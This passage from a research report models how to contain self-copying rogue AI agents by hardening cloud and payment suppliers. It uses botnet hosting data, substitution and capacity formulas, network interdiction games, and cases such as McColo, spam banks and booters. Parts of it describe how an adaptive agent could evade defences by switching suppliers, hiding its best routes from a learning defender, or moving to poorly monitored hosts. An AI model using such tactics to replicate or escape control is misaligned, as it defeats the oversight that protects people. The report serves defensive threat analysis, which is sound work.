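A bigger problem is that abusers may not choose suppliers in the same proportions as everyone else. There are no data on which suppliers self-copying AI agents use, but there are for botnets, networks of infected machines that criminals direct through control servers. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2026) counted 14,952 new control servers between January and June 2026 and listed the networks that hosted the most. The table compares these counts with shares of second-quarter cloud spending from CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026), except for Alibaba, whose share is from the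 third quarter.

| Provider | Share of cloud spending | Share of new botnet control servers |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 28% | 2.2% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 1.2% |
| Google | 15% | 1.0% at most |
| Alibaba | 4% | 3.9% |
| DigitalOcean | not among the leaders | 6.8% |
| Stark Industries | not among the leaders | 6.2% |

The three companies with 63% of the spending hosted less than 5% of the control servers. DigitalOcean, a much smaller American provider, hosted the most, and Stark Industries came second. Spamhaus describes Stark as a "bulletproof" host, one that shields criminal customers, and says it is widely thought to be run by and for Russian-linked attackers. The control servers were also far more spread out than lawful spending. The 20 most used networks hosted only 48% of them, and the Herfindahl index for control servers was at most about 220.

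Low prices and lax checks probably explain part of the difference. Interisle's *Cybercrime Supply Chain Studies* (2026) found that criminals go wherever resources are cheapest and easiest to acquire. Newer domain endings, such as .xyz and .lol, accounted for 43% of the domains linked to cybercrime in the 2026 study, although they had only about 12% of the market a year earlier.

Other kinds of abuse give different rankings. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity in Hosting Networks (ASNs)* (2026) ranks two very large companies, Cloudflare and Amazon, first and second for phishing attacks between February and April. The Center's *Malware Activity in Hosting Networks (ASNs)* (2026) ranks a little-known company, CTG Server, first for malware from January to March. A defender therefore can't assume that abusers either avoid or prefer the market leaders.

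It is hard to tell which of these rankings AI agents would resemble. A botnet control server can run on a very cheap machine, while a capable AI model usually needs GPUs, which fewer companies rent out. AI agents could therefore be concentrated among fewer suppliers than botnet servers are. Amazon and Microsoft may also have low numbers partly because of checks they already carry out. If so, criminals would use them more if those checks were weaker.

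### What happens when blocked demand moves elsewhere

A simple model can combine the size of the hardened suppliers with the ease of replacing them. It is this report's own, and nobody has tested it on AI agents. Let R₀ be the average number of new copies that one copy starts in its lifetime when no supplier is hardened. Suppose that a share b of those copies would run on certain suppliers, and that these suppliers now refuse all of them. A fraction s of the blocked copies finds another supplier, which is the substitution defined at the beginning. The copies that still start are the share 1 − b that never needed the hardened suppliers, plus the share bs that moved. The new reproduction number is therefore

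R = R₀(1 − b(1 − s))

and the population dies out if

b(1 − s) > 1 − 1/R₀

The right-hand side is the critical immunized fraction for random immunization. The term b(1 − s) on the left takes the place of the immune share of nodes. Hardened suppliers therefore count as immune only to the extent that agents can't replace them.

If R₀ is 3 and b is 0.63, the combined share of the three largest cloud providers in the second quarter of 2026, then R is 1.11 with no substitution, and the population still grows, but barely. If half of the blocked copies find another supplier, R is 2.06. If 90% do, R is 2.81, so hardening nearly two thirds of the market hardly reduces it.

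The next table gives the largest share of blocked copies that could move elsewhere without R rising above 1.

| R₀ | b = 0.63 | b = 0.80 | b = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 74% | 79% | 82% |
| 1.5 | 47% | 58% | 65% |
| 2 | 21% | 38% | 47% |
| 3 | cannot reach 1 | 17% | 30% |

Hardening the leading suppliers could be enough to contain agents that barely manage to replicate, even if most of the agents it blocks find another supplier. Against more capable agents, hardening has to cover nearly the whole market and leave them few alternatives. R₀ is likely to rise as models improve, which would move defenders into the lower rows of the table.

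The model is sensitive to b. If AI agents chose their hosts as botnet operators do, the three leaders' share would be below 0.05, and R would stay near 2.9 even with no substitution. Hardening the 20 networks with the most control servers would lower R to about 1.6. In that case, a defender should rank suppliers by how much abuse they host, even if their share of lawful trade is small.

Imperfect hardening weakens the effect further. If the checks stop only a share e of the copies that try to use the hardened suppliers, b in the formula becomes b × e. In the example without substitution, R rises from 1.11 to 1.30 when e = 0.9.

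There is little evidence about s, and a single number may not be enough. Early in 2026, after the criminal hosting service CrazyRDP had disappeared, Spamhaus predicted that its customers would move to other hosts and that abuse would not fall for long. It named Contabo, DigitalOcean and ColoCrossing as networks where botnet control servers might increase. In the first half of the year, new control servers rose by 8% at Contabo but fell by 29% at DigitalOcean, 19% at ColoCrossing and 30% worldwide. Substitution may therefore have been lower than Spamhaus expected. But the figures do not track individual operators, and some of the demand may have gone to Stark Industries, which had not been in the previous top 20 but hosted 931 new control servers in the same period.

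Substitution probably also rises with time. An agent that has met one refusal may need a while to find another supplier, but later copies can go there directly. An agent at level 4 would do this by design. An adversary could even plan to avoid the hardened suppliers from the start, so that R returns to R₀. In the meantime, refusals still cost such an agent money, because its revenue has to cover failed attempts. If that makes some copies unprofitable, R₀ falls too.

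### Spare capacity as a ceiling

The formula for R assumes that the other suppliers always have spare capacity. That is reasonable while copies are rare, but each copy takes up computing that another can't use. Crawley and Tanaka make the same assumption in their growth model, and note that if computing became scarce, the number of units added per member would have to depend on population size.

Let K be the number of copies that the spare capacity of the unhardened suppliers can hold. If each attempt to start a copy there finds a free place with probability 1 − n/K, where n is the number already running, then for an R above 1 the population levels off at

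n = K(1 − 1/R)

This has the same form as the steady state of the SIS model on a network where every node has about the same number of links, with places on servers as the nodes. If agents keep searching until they find a free place, the population will settle closer to K, but it can't exceed K.

Suppose substitution is complete, so that s is 1 and R equals R₀. With an R₀ of 3 and room for 10,000 copies, the population levels off at about 6,700. The hardened companies' market share no longer appears in the formula, so the result is the same whether they had 30% of the market or 63%. The population is instead proportional to the room left outside those companies, and halving that room to 5,000 copies would halve the population. Where agents can switch easily, the amount of computing still open to them therefore matters more to a defender than the leaders' market share.

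Hardening the leaders still helps, because it keeps the agents from using the leaders' spare capacity. This fits Qu and colleagues' view that central control affects how common the agents are. But a low enough ceiling on the number of copies can also affect whether the agents survive, because small populations can die out by chance. If there is room for only 100 copies and R is 1.11, about ten run at a time and the population lasts roughly 20 copy lifetimes on average. If R is 2.06, about half the places are full and extinction takes hundreds of millions of lifetimes. A low ceiling can therefore eliminate a population only if something else has already brought R close to 1.

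Cooperation between agents makes the ceiling more important. In Crawley and Tanaka's illustration, a population had to exceed about 463 copies before it could grow by itself. If the unhardened suppliers had room for only 400 copies, such a population would shrink even if its developer started it with all 400.

The real value of K is also unknown, but it could be large. The companies outside the top three took in about $65 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If agents could rent 1% of that computing, they could run about 300,000 copies around the clock at $1 an hour per copy, or about 3,000 at $100 an hour. Whether the ceiling offers real protection therefore depends largely on how much computing a capable agent needs.

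The spare capacity of smaller suppliers limits K only in the short term. *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026) reports that all three leading clouds were short of capacity in the third quarter, and customers they cannot serve may fill up smaller suppliers, leaving less room for agents at first. But an agent with money can outbid another customer for a busy machine. If rogue copies leave the hardened clouds for smaller ones, lawful customers may also move the other way, into the capacity the copies left. Over a longer period, K includes every machine that agents can afford to rent from a supplier that will accept them.

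Money can then become the tighter limit. Hyperdimensional describes the need to find and pay for computing as the only intrinsic limit on how far AI agents can replicate, and expects competition among agents to push the price of simple online work down to subsistence level. If the agents earned $10 million a quarter in total, they could pay for about 4,500 copies at a dollar an hour each, however many machines were available. Higher rents or greater difficulty getting paid would reduce this number. The limit would not apply to agents running on stolen computing.

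The agents' finances may also contain a chokepoint. Qu and colleagues describe two arrangements. In one, all copies share a single wallet that the developer set up. In the other, each copy has its own wallet but sends part of its surplus to the developer. The researchers expect both arrangements to appear before fully independent copies do, because both make money for developers. With a shared wallet, the developer can stop the copies from operating or replicating by withdrawing the funds, even if the copies are spread over dozens of cloud providers.

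## Interdiction games against an adversary who reroutes

Agents that can switch between cloud providers may all still depend on one payment service or wallet. If they do, a defender gains more from protecting that service than from protecting the largest provider. Immunization models do not account for this switching because a virus does not choose its path. Interdiction means blocking or inspecting parts of a network to stop an adversary from using it. Interdiction models assume that the adversary sees or guesses where the defences are and takes the best remaining route.

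The field has military origins. Its earliest example may be a 1955 RAND Corporation report that studied the Soviet railway network for the US Air Force (Ketkov and Prokopyev, 2018, *On Greedy and Strategic Evaders in Sequential Interdiction Settings with Incomplete Information*).

### Maximum flow and minimum cut

A basic interdiction model has a starting point, a destination and links with limited capacity. The maximum flow is the most that can travel from the start to the destination in a given time. A cut is a set of links that includes at least one link from every route, and its capacity is the total capacity of those links. All of the flow has to cross every cut, so it can't exceed the capacity of any of them. The maximum flow equals the capacity of the cut with the least capacity. This result is the max-flow min-cut theorem, which *Security Games in Network Flow Problems* (Dahan and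 Amin, 2016) credits to Ford and Fulkerson.

For AI agents, the flow could be the number of new copies per day. Suppose each copy must go through a payment service and then a cloud provider, and every payment service works with every provider. Two payment services can handle 60 and 40 purchases a day, and four providers have room for 50, 30, 20 and 10 new copies a day. The payment stage has a capacity of 100 and the provider stage 110, so the maximum flow is 100. Closing only the largest provider reduces it to 60, and closing only the larger payment service reduces it to 40.

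That result depends on the payment services having little spare capacity. If each could handle any number of purchases, closing one would achieve nothing, because all the copies would pay through the other. Closing the largest provider would still cut the flow from 110 to 60.

### When the defender moves first

Wollmer in 1964 and Wood in 1993 studied how to choose which links to block. In the leader-follower form of the problem, the defender moves first, and the adversary sees the result and sends as much as possible through what remains. Let x_a be 1 if the defender blocks link a and 0 otherwise. Blocking the link costs r_a, and the defender has a budget of B. The adversary sends an amount y_a through link a, which has a capacity of u_a. The defender then solves

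min over x of [ max over y of the total flow ]

subject to 0 ≤ y_a ≤ u_a(1 − x_a) and Σ r_a x_a ≤ B

As in any flow problem, whatever enters a node between the start and the destination also has to leave it.

The inner problem is a maximum-flow problem, which a computer can solve quickly, but the outer problem is much harder. According to *On the power of randomization in network interdiction* (2013), Wollmer found a fast method for planar networks, which can be drawn without crossing links. Wood showed that the problem is strongly NP-complete for general networks, so no known method is fast in every case.

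The best pair of links to block may not include the best single link. In the example with unlimited payment capacity, a defender who can close only one company should choose the largest provider. A defender who can close two should close both payment services, which stops the flow completely. A method that picks the best target and then the next best would miss this pair.

Blocking can also serve to make the adversary's route more expensive. Israeli and Wood (2002), in *Shortest‐Path Network Interdiction*, gave the defender the goal of maximizing the length of the shortest remaining route, where length can stand for cost, time or risk. If link a normally costs c_a and interdiction adds d_a, the problem becomes

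max over x of [ min over routes of Σ (c_a + d_a x_a) ]

where the sum covers the links on the route. This problem is also NP-hard. Israeli and Wood's methods break it into a problem for each side and were orders of magnitude faster than solving the whole problem directly.

Computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle to interdicting AI agents. There are only 9,880 ways to choose three suppliers out of 40, and a computer can try them all. It is much harder to find out which routes the agents could use and how much capacity each one has.

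### Inspections the evader can't see

If the adversary always sees the defence first, a single inspection point is useless unless every route passes through it. A defender can do better by keeping its location secret. Washburn and Wood analysed this situation in *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction* (1995), with drug smuggling in Latin America and the Caribbean in mind. In their model, an evader picks a route between two points while an inspector picks one link to watch, and neither knows the other's choice.

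Suppose that inspecting a link always catches an evader who uses it. If the smallest cut has c links, the evader's chance of being caught is 1/c when both sides play as well as possible. *Adversary Games in Secure/Reliable Network Routing* (Calinescu, Kapoor and colleagues, 2012) describes the strategies that lead to this result. The inspector picks one of the c links in the smallest cut at random. Every route crosses at least one of these links, so the chance of catching the evader is at least 1/c. The evader can always find c routes that share no links, and picks one of those at random. Any inspected link lies on at most one of these routes, so the chance is at most 1/c.

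In the example with four providers, treat each payment service and each provider as a link that the defender can inspect.

| Routes open to the agent | Smallest cut | Chance of catching it if the inspection is secret | Chance if the agent sees it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four providers behind one payment service | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, with a second independent payment service | 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
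| The same, with a further path that needs no payment | 3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Doubling the number of providers to eight or giving one provider 90% of the market would not change any number in the table. A stage that every route must pass through is therefore more useful to a defender than a large supplier with competitors. Inspection at a single payment service also doesn't have to be secret, because an agent that knows about it still can't avoid it.

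The second row applies only if the payment services are independent. If both rely on the same bank or card network, that company is a cut of size one. A path that the defender has overlooked makes the true cut larger than the defender thinks.

If every attempt to start a copy is a separate round, and a caught copy never starts, these chances reduce the reproduction number R from its original value R₀ to R₀(1 − 1/c). With two payment services, an R₀ of 3 falls to 1.5, and the population still grows. An R₀ of 1.5 falls to 0.75, so the population shrinks.

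A real payment company can check all its customers, so a defender can make several inspections at once. With m secret inspections per round, the chance of catching the evader is m/c, up to 1. To be certain of catching the evader, the defender must have checks at every company in the smallest cut, so the size of that cut, c, is also the smallest number of companies that have to cooperate.

Checks are also imperfect, and a weak one can change which stage is the better target. Let p_a be the chance that an inspection of link a catches an evader who uses it. The inspector can make all the links in a cut equally risky by visiting each with a probability proportional to 1/p_a, and the chance of catching the evader is then

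1 / Σ (1/p_a)

with the sum taken over the cut. If one payment service catches 90% of the rogue agents it inspects and the other 30%, the defender should inspect the weaker one three quarters of the time, and will catch 22.5% of agents. Now suppose that there is only one payment service and its check catches just 20%. Inspecting the four providers at random would catch 25% if those checks never failed, so the providers would be the better place to look. A chokepoint with a poor check may be worth less than several parallel suppliers with good ones.

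### Several checks, hidden routes and imperfect evaders

In *Probability Distributions on Partially Ordered Sets and Network Interdiction Games*, Dahan, Amin and Jaillet (2018) model a defender who can inspect any number of links at random, paying for each, and an adversary who pays for transport, including detours. They show how to compute both sides' best strategies in polynomial time, meaning that the computation grows manageably with the size of the network. In this more general game, the best defence may inspect several links on the same route, so a single cut no longer identifies every link worth inspecting.

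Baïou and Barahona (2016), in *Network Disconnection Games*, give another reason for checks at more than one stage. An evader may slip past any one checkpoint, so a group of defenders has a better chance of catching it if their checkpoints form several cuts with no links in common. In the compute example, the payment services form one cut and the providers another. If every company checks all its customers and catches half of the rogue agents, one stage stops 50% of them and the two together stop 75%, assuming the checks fail independently. The second stage adds much less if both rely on the same evidence about the customer.

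All these calculations assume that the defender knows the network. Ketkov and Prokopyev study a defender who starts with little or no knowledge of it and learns by watching the evader. In each round the defender blocks up to k known links, the evader takes some open route, and the defender sees which one. Earlier work by Borrero and colleagues, which Ketkov and Prokopyev summarize, considered an evader who always takes the shortest open route. It found that if the defender blocks the most damaging set of known links each round, then after a finite number of rounds they do as well as a defender who knew the whole network from the start.

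An evader who plans ahead can exploit this policy, because the defender learns from every route the evader takes. In Ketkov and Prokopyev's simulations, an evader who considered what each trip would reveal consistently did better than one who always took the shortest route. Similarly, a patient AI agent might use a second-best supplier to keep a better one off the defender's list. Seeing no abuse at a supplier is therefore only weak evidence that agents couldn't use it.

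Real evaders also make mistakes. Mai, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Stackelberg Network Interdiction against a Boundedly Rational Adversary*, assume that an adversary takes a route with probability proportional to exp(U/μ), where U is the route's total value to the adversary and μ measures how erratic the choices are. When μ is near zero, the adversary almost always takes the best route. With two routes whose values differ by two units, the adversary takes the worse one 12% of the time when μ is 1 and 27% of the time when μ is 2.

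This makes the defender's problem hard to solve, because the number of possible routes is enormous and improving a plan step by step may not lead to the best one. Mai and colleagues showed that the defender can find the best plan efficiently if the adversary can pass through at most one protected node. That restriction would fit agents that deal with only one company that checks its customers.

An erratic adversary will sometimes run into a defence that a perfect one would avoid, so the figures for perfect play give the minimum chance of interdiction that the defender can guarantee. But it would be risky to count on AI agents making mistakes, because if copies share what they learn, all of them can correct their choices after one fails.

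### Cocaine traffickers as a test of rerouting

The cocaine trade provides the longest record of interdiction against an adaptive opponent. The United States budgeted $4.7 billion for drug interdiction in 2016. Between 1996 and 2017, the area that traffickers used between South America and the US grew from 2 million to 7 million square miles. Magliocca, McSweeney and colleagues (2019) built NarcoLogic, a simulation of Central America, to test whether interdiction itself had caused traffickers to spread (*Modeling cocaine traffickers and counterdrug interdiction forces as a complex adaptive system*).

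The simulation runs for 180 monthly steps up to 2014. Two competing trafficking organizations decide which places to use, and local groups in those places buy shipments and pass them on. Using fewer intermediaries leaves more profit for each, but it makes trips longer and easier to intercept. An organization expands into new places when its losses exceed what it will tolerate, and it consolidates its routes and drops the riskiest places when losses are low. A single interdiction force watches the routes where it expects the most success, based partly on past seizures, and its capacity grows if it seizes more than its target.

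Magliocca and colleagues compared the simulation's results with a US government database of known cocaine shipments. The simulation reproduced the trade's southward shift through Central America. In seven of the eight areas examined, the simulated volumes were broadly consistent with the records, and in five, changes in volume over time matched to a statistically significant degree. A version without the two organizations, in which local groups made all the decisions, did much worse. Part of this agreement was expected because the researchers had fitted the model to data from some of the same areas.

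They then varied the number of routes that the force could watch, from a baseline of 125 a month. With more capacity, the force seized more cocaine by volume, and the typical delivery became smaller. But increasing capacity above the baseline did not significantly change the total value of the seizures, and it did not reduce the number of places that traffickers used. The traffickers had adapted so that the shipments they lost were worth less. Interdiction therefore appeared to improve by its usual measure, tonnes seized, without costing the traffickers more money.

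The researchers conclude that interdiction has made trafficking so widespread. The simulation only partly supports this, because it was designed so that traffickers start using new places after heavy losses. The stronger evidence is that this simple rule reproduced much of where and when real traffickers moved.

Poor placement of the interdiction forces could explain the disappointing results, so a later version used an optimization program to place them. Magliocca, Price and colleagues (2022), in *Coupling agent-based simulation and spatial optimization models*, tested 24 combinations of forces, running each 30 times. Every month, the program chose the locations that would cover the most estimated traffic, within legal limits on where each kind of force could operate. Adding forces again increased the number of seizures and the volume seized, but it did not significantly change the total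 value seized or the number of routes in use. The traffickers sent smaller shipments over shorter distances and spread them more evenly.

The optimization placed forces where it predicted traffic would go next but, unlike a leader-follower model, did not account for how traffickers would respond. The results therefore don't show that every kind of optimized interdiction fails. Magliocca and colleagues also warn that nobody can currently validate the combined model, that only its qualitative results are reliable, and that its traffickers can probably change routes more easily than real ones.

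Dutch police data suggest something similar. In *The Relative Ineffectiveness of Criminal Network Disruption*, Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot (2014) simulated attacks on a criminal network involved in growing cannabis. The network could replace the people it lost, and targeted attacks sometimes left it more efficient than before. However, the reorganized network was also less secure, which gave the police new opportunities to disrupt it. The researchers recommended intervening early, before a network has organized itself to be resilient, and expected successful disruption to take a long time.

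Studies summarized in *Explainable multi-agent learning for adaptive terrorist network disruption* found that Mafia-type networks were more fragile than decentralized ones under targeted attack but often recovered faster. Measurements taken just after an attack can therefore misrepresent its lasting effect.

### Epidemics in which the links change

Some epidemic models also let the network change in response to the infection. In the SIS model, recovered nodes can catch the infection again. *Epidemic dynamics on an adaptive network* (Gross, D'Lima and Blasius, 2006) adds one rule to this model, which lets a healthy node replace its link to an infected neighbour with one to another healthy node, much as people avoid somebody who is ill.

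Rewiring away from infected nodes makes it harder for an infection to get started. Suppose healthy neighbours drop an infected contact at an average rate of w per recovery period. A link to an infected node then lasts until the node recovers or the neighbour leaves, so while cases are rare, R falls from λ⟨k⟩ to about λ⟨k⟩/(1 + w). With a spreading rate λ of 0.25 and an average of six links per node (⟨k⟩), R is 1.5 without rewiring and 0.75 if w is 1.

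But rewiring also concentrates links among the healthy nodes, which makes them more vulnerable to a large outbreak. Gross and colleagues found a range of spreading rates at which a few cases die out but an established epidemic persists, so an epidemic in this range is much easier to prevent than to end.

In the model, healthy nodes slow the infection by moving away from it. A rogue agent instead keeps R up by switching from immune suppliers to those that will still serve it, as in the earlier model of substitution between suppliers. An operator can also arrange alternatives in advance, whereas people avoiding an illness react to the cases around them.

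### When interdiction still pays

Interdiction can succeed without closing every route if the remaining ones cost too much. Suppose an agent can run a copy by four routes, which cost $10, $12, $15 and $40 a day, and each copy earns $14 a day. Blocking the cheapest route raises the cost to $12, and the copy still makes a profit. Blocking the two cheapest raises it to $15, and the copy loses money although two routes are still open. If each copy earned $30 a day, the defender would have to block three.

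Cocaine traffickers can absorb large losses because their margins are so high. In NarcoLogic, a kilogram is worth $4,500 in Panama and nearly doubles in value over the next 1,000 kilometres. An AI agent that barely earns its running costs couldn't absorb such losses, so interdiction could hurt it far more. The evidence on cocaine enforcement is mixed. Magliocca and colleagues cite research linking enforcement to higher prices than a legal market would have, but also report that US wholesale prices have fallen considerably since 1980.

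Delay can help even if every blocked agent eventually finds another supplier. If a copy runs for 20 days on average and starts a new one every 10 days, R is 2. If refusals lengthen the search for a supplier so that each copy starts a new one only every 25 days, R is 0.8 and the population dies out. This works only if something else, such as detection or a lack of money, still stops copies after 20 days on average.

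An agent that has to move gives defenders more chances to notice it, because it must open new accounts and deal with unfamiliar companies. An observant defender can also learn something about the network from each new route the agent uses. In Baïou and Barahona's model, the largest number of separate cuts equals the number of links on the shortest route, so a defender who forces agents onto longer routes gains extra stages at which to check them. But the gain depends on where the agents go. NarcoLogic's traffickers moved into remote areas where detection was less likely, and an agent that moves to a supplier with poor records and no interest in reporting abuse may also become harder to detect.

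## What happened when online criminals lost their suppliers

Researchers have measured what happened when spammers and other online criminals lost a bank, a host or a payment service. Nobody has comparable data on AI agents, so these cases are the closest test of whether blocking a chokepoint works. The comparison is useful because a spam business, like a self-sovereign agent, rents most of what it needs from other companies and has to earn more than it spends.

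### The banks behind spam

Spammers usually worked on commission, sending people to an online shop in return for 30% to 50% of each sale. The organization behind the shop, known as an affiliate program, took the payment and arranged delivery. Every sale needed a domain name, web servers, a bank to accept the shop's card payments, and somebody to ship the goods. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for which of these had the fewest alternative suppliers.

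Researchers collected nearly a billion links from spam between August and October 2010 and visited sites that accounted for 98% of them. After grouping pages with similar content, they matched the shops selling pharmaceuticals, fake luxury goods and counterfeit software to 45 affiliate programs. Anyone can look up a site's domain registrar and host, but not its bank, so the researchers attempted 120 purchases, each with a different prepaid Visa card. Of these, 76 were authorized, and the card issuer's records identified the bank collecting the money for each shop.

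Only 13 banks appeared in these records, and three of them handled the payments for more than 95% of the goods advertised in the spam. These banks were hard to replace because a new bank account for card payments took days or weeks to arrange, and few banks knowingly accepted this kind of business. NauNet, a Russian registrar, was not much of a chokepoint even though it had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains. There were about 900 accredited registrars, and a new domain cost less than a dollar in bulk. Hosting was also cheap, and thousands of companies offered it.

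The researchers kept buying for another four months. Several programs changed banks during that time, but only one new bank appeared, which showed that willing banks were scarce. Hardly anyone was yet trying to close the sellers' accounts, so the purchases didn't show what would happen if the sellers lost their banks.

### Closing the sellers' accounts

In late 2011, brand owners began to file complaints against sellers of counterfeits. A brand owner made a test purchase and reported the shop to the card network. The network then traced the shop's bank and told it to act or face fines. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 affiliate programs through this period by placing 429 successful orders over two years. They also obtained the dates of about 170 complaints.

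All but a handful of the accounts disappeared within 30 days of the complaint. To see what the sellers did next, McCoy and colleagues looked at their own next order with a program after one of its accounts went out of use.

| Next order | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint, pharmacies (32) | Complaint, software (16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid through the same bank | 36% | 9% | 13% |
| Paid through a different bank | 45% | 78% | 50% |
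| No further successful order | 18% | 13% | 38% |

Complaints against pharmacies usually forced them to change banks, but didn't make them more likely to stop taking orders altogether. Software sellers were about twice as likely to stop taking orders after a complaint, although that is only six accounts out of 16.

The sellers' own messages are stronger evidence. In late November 2011, one program selling counterfeit software told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A participant on a Russian-language forum soon reported that "all OEM affiliate programs have closed", using the trade's name for counterfeit software. This was a slight exaggeration, since at least two programs kept their accounts despite repeated complaints. A Latvian bank that served several of the sellers also collapsed around the same time, so the complaints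 were not the only pressure on them.

McCoy and colleagues think the software campaign succeeded because one large manufacturer targeted every program and then each new account. A bank that took on such a client could expect trouble almost immediately. Complaints against pharmacies were less consistent, and pharmacies were a larger and more profitable business.

A test purchase cost a few tens of dollars, but a seller who lost a merchant account could also lose the money the bank was holding back, in many cases more than $1 million. Banks that accept risky merchants commonly hold back 10% of the merchants' revenue for three to six months. Pharmacies that began screening buyers to keep out test purchases also drove away real customers. Some software sellers turned to PayPal and Bitcoin, apparently without success.

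The share of accounts with no further successful order may overstate how many sellers had lost the ability to take payments. All the orders used Visa, and a shop that refused one may have suspected a test purchase rather than lacked a bank.

### McColo and the return of spam

Spammers had lost a major host three years earlier. McColo, a Californian hosting company, housed the control servers for botnets that sent more than 75% of the world's spam, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009). Complaints to the company had achieved nothing. On November 11, 2008, the two firms that connected McColo to the internet cut it off after seeing the findings of a *Washington Post* investigation. The computers that sent the spam were still infected, but they could no longer reach the servers that gave them instructions.

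In *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, Clayton (2009) examined seven weeks of email at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Spam fell sharply and varied much less from day to day, as one would expect after the loss of a few very large senders. The size of the fall depended on where in the system it was measured. Rejected messages to non-existent addresses dropped from as many as 900,000 a day to about 50,000, a much steeper decline than in spam overall.

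Published estimates of the fall in spam ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus recorded about 60% fewer attempts to deliver spam, and suspected that the lowest estimates came from people who counted only the spam that got past their blocklists. When McColo regained a connection for a few hours, its botnets started sending spam again, which is good evidence that the disconnection caused the fall.

Shortly after the shutdown, Schneier's *Most Spam Came from a Single Web Hosting Firm* quoted a forecast that spam would recover in about a week. Virus Bulletin reported that volumes began to rise after two weeks and took four months to return to their old level. If spam initially fell by 60% and recovered steadily from the second week on, the shutdown prevented about six weeks' worth of spam.

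These figures also give a rough estimate of substitution. If McColo's botnets sent 75% of all spam and the total fell by 60%, then about 20% of the blocked spam was replaced almost at once. After four months, all of it had been replaced.

Google's spam researchers thought spammers were adopting new strategies to avoid another such shutdown, possibly including sturdier botnets that each sent less spam (Hines 2009, in *Google*). *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) found that spam had fallen in 87% of the regions that sent it, but the total recovered anyway.

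### A host with hundreds of suppliers

A host that tolerates abuse is easy to find if it runs its own network, as McColo did, because the abuse is concentrated there. Later hosts of this kind rented servers from ordinary companies instead. Dutch and Thai police shut down one of the largest, MaxiDed, in May 2018, and *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) analysed more than seven years of its seized records.

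MaxiDed was a marketplace where 14 outside merchants listed servers from 394 lawful hosting companies, often stating which kinds of abuse they would allow. MaxiDed kept 20% of each sale. Fifteen of the hosting companies supplied half of all the abuse-tolerant servers sold, but they were not a chokepoint because the merchants could have moved to any of several hundred others. The two largest merchants had only five of the top 15 in common. Supply also far exceeded demand, since customers bought only about 20% of the abuse-tolerant packages on offer.

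Supply was more concentrated among the merchants, two of whom offered 89% of the abuse-tolerant packages and made at least 70% of the sales. But they would have been very hard for an outside investigator to find, because even MaxiDed's customers didn't know they existed. In a sample of servers from reputable hosting companies, public address records named a further customer in only 24% of cases, and that customer was never MaxiDed. Resellers cause the same problem in samples of abusive accounts.

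Shutting down single servers did little harm to MaxiDed, because its customers paid in advance and got no refund. In every risk category, at least three quarters of the servers were not shut down early. Customers limited their losses by renting for shorter periods when the activity was riskier. In the riskiest category they typically rented for a month, and those whose servers were shut down early lost a median of six days.

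Providers also charged fairly little extra for tolerating abuse. The median abuse-tolerant server cost 40% to 54% more than the median ordinary server of the same type, although servers for the riskiest uses cost about three and a half times as much as servers that allowed no abuse.

Payments would have been a better target in MaxiDed's early years, when most of its revenue came through one service, WebMoney. MaxiDed had difficulty using PayPal from 2015, but by then it was already taking Bitcoin, and it added eight more cryptocurrencies around the end of 2017.

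Noroozian and colleagues conclude that the remaining options were to take down the marketplace or raise its costs. MaxiDed made about $280,000 on revenue of $3.4 million over the whole period, before paying for staff and offices, so a 9% rise in its other costs would have wiped out the profit. Its margin would have been higher if its owners had paid for the servers they used for a file-sharing business, which ran up a debt of about $400,000. MaxiDed could probably have passed some extra costs on to its customers, but demand was weak, so it would probably have lost some of them.

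### PayPal, police and attacks for hire

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or an internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks by subscription, often for as little as $10 a month. In 2014, most booters took payment mainly through PayPal. Karami, Park and McCoy (2016), in *Stress Testing the Booters*, monitored the PayPal accounts of 23 fairly stable booters for about six weeks, then started reporting the accounts to PayPal, which investigated and froze them.

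Before the reports began, 70% to 80% of the booters could take PayPal payments on a typical day. That share fell to about half within two days and later to about 10%, then fluctuated between 10% and 30% until monitoring ended in July. The average PayPal account lasted nearly eight days before the reports and about three afterwards. Seven of the booters closed. Most of the others switched to alternatives such as Bitcoin, so a booter without PayPal could still be selling attacks.

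The study had no comparison group. It also selected booters that had been able to use PayPal at least half the time beforehand, so some decline was likely anyway. But that selection does not easily explain a fall that began within a day or two of the first reports. Karami and colleagues left open whether the effect would last.

Other evidence suggests that booters lost many customers when they lost PayPal. Of the people who registered with a booter that accepted only Bitcoin, fewer than 2% bought a subscription, compared with 15% and 23% at two booters that took PayPal. The Bitcoin-only booter had also been in the news, which may have attracted people who were only curious. At vDOS, another large booter, monthly revenue fell from more than $42,000 to just over $20,000 after PayPal began acting against it in 2015, according to a PYMNTS report on research at New York University. Such a drop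 did not necessarily put a booter out of business. Noroozian and colleagues cite a study of one that remained profitable by moving to cryptocurrency.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used a regression model of five years of attack measurements, along with booters' self-published activity figures, to estimate the effects of police action. It found that widespread arrests and takedowns, the closure of the booter section on Hackforums, and advertising worked. It also recommended targeting the people who manage the servers, because this work requires some skill but is tedious and has low status. These people may be harder to replace than the servers.

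Police later seized booter websites in two international waves. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a summary by Cambridge researchers of their 2025 study, reports that DDoS attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40% after the first wave, in December 2022. Attacks returned to their earlier level after about six weeks, and in some datasets exceeded it. The first wave therefore prevented at most as many attacks as would normally occur in two and a half weeks. The second wave, in May 2023, had almost no measurable effect. Two major booters kept steady business through both waves, according to their own figures.

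### Why some cut-offs lasted longer

| Supplier or service lost | Substitutes | Time to replace or recover | Effect | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks for counterfeit software | Few willing banks | Days or weeks per account | Most sellers closed | Sellers |
| Banks for pharmacies | Few willing banks | Days or weeks per account | Most changed banks, some closed | Sellers |
| McColo | Thousands of hosts | Four months | Spam fell by about 60% | Spammers |
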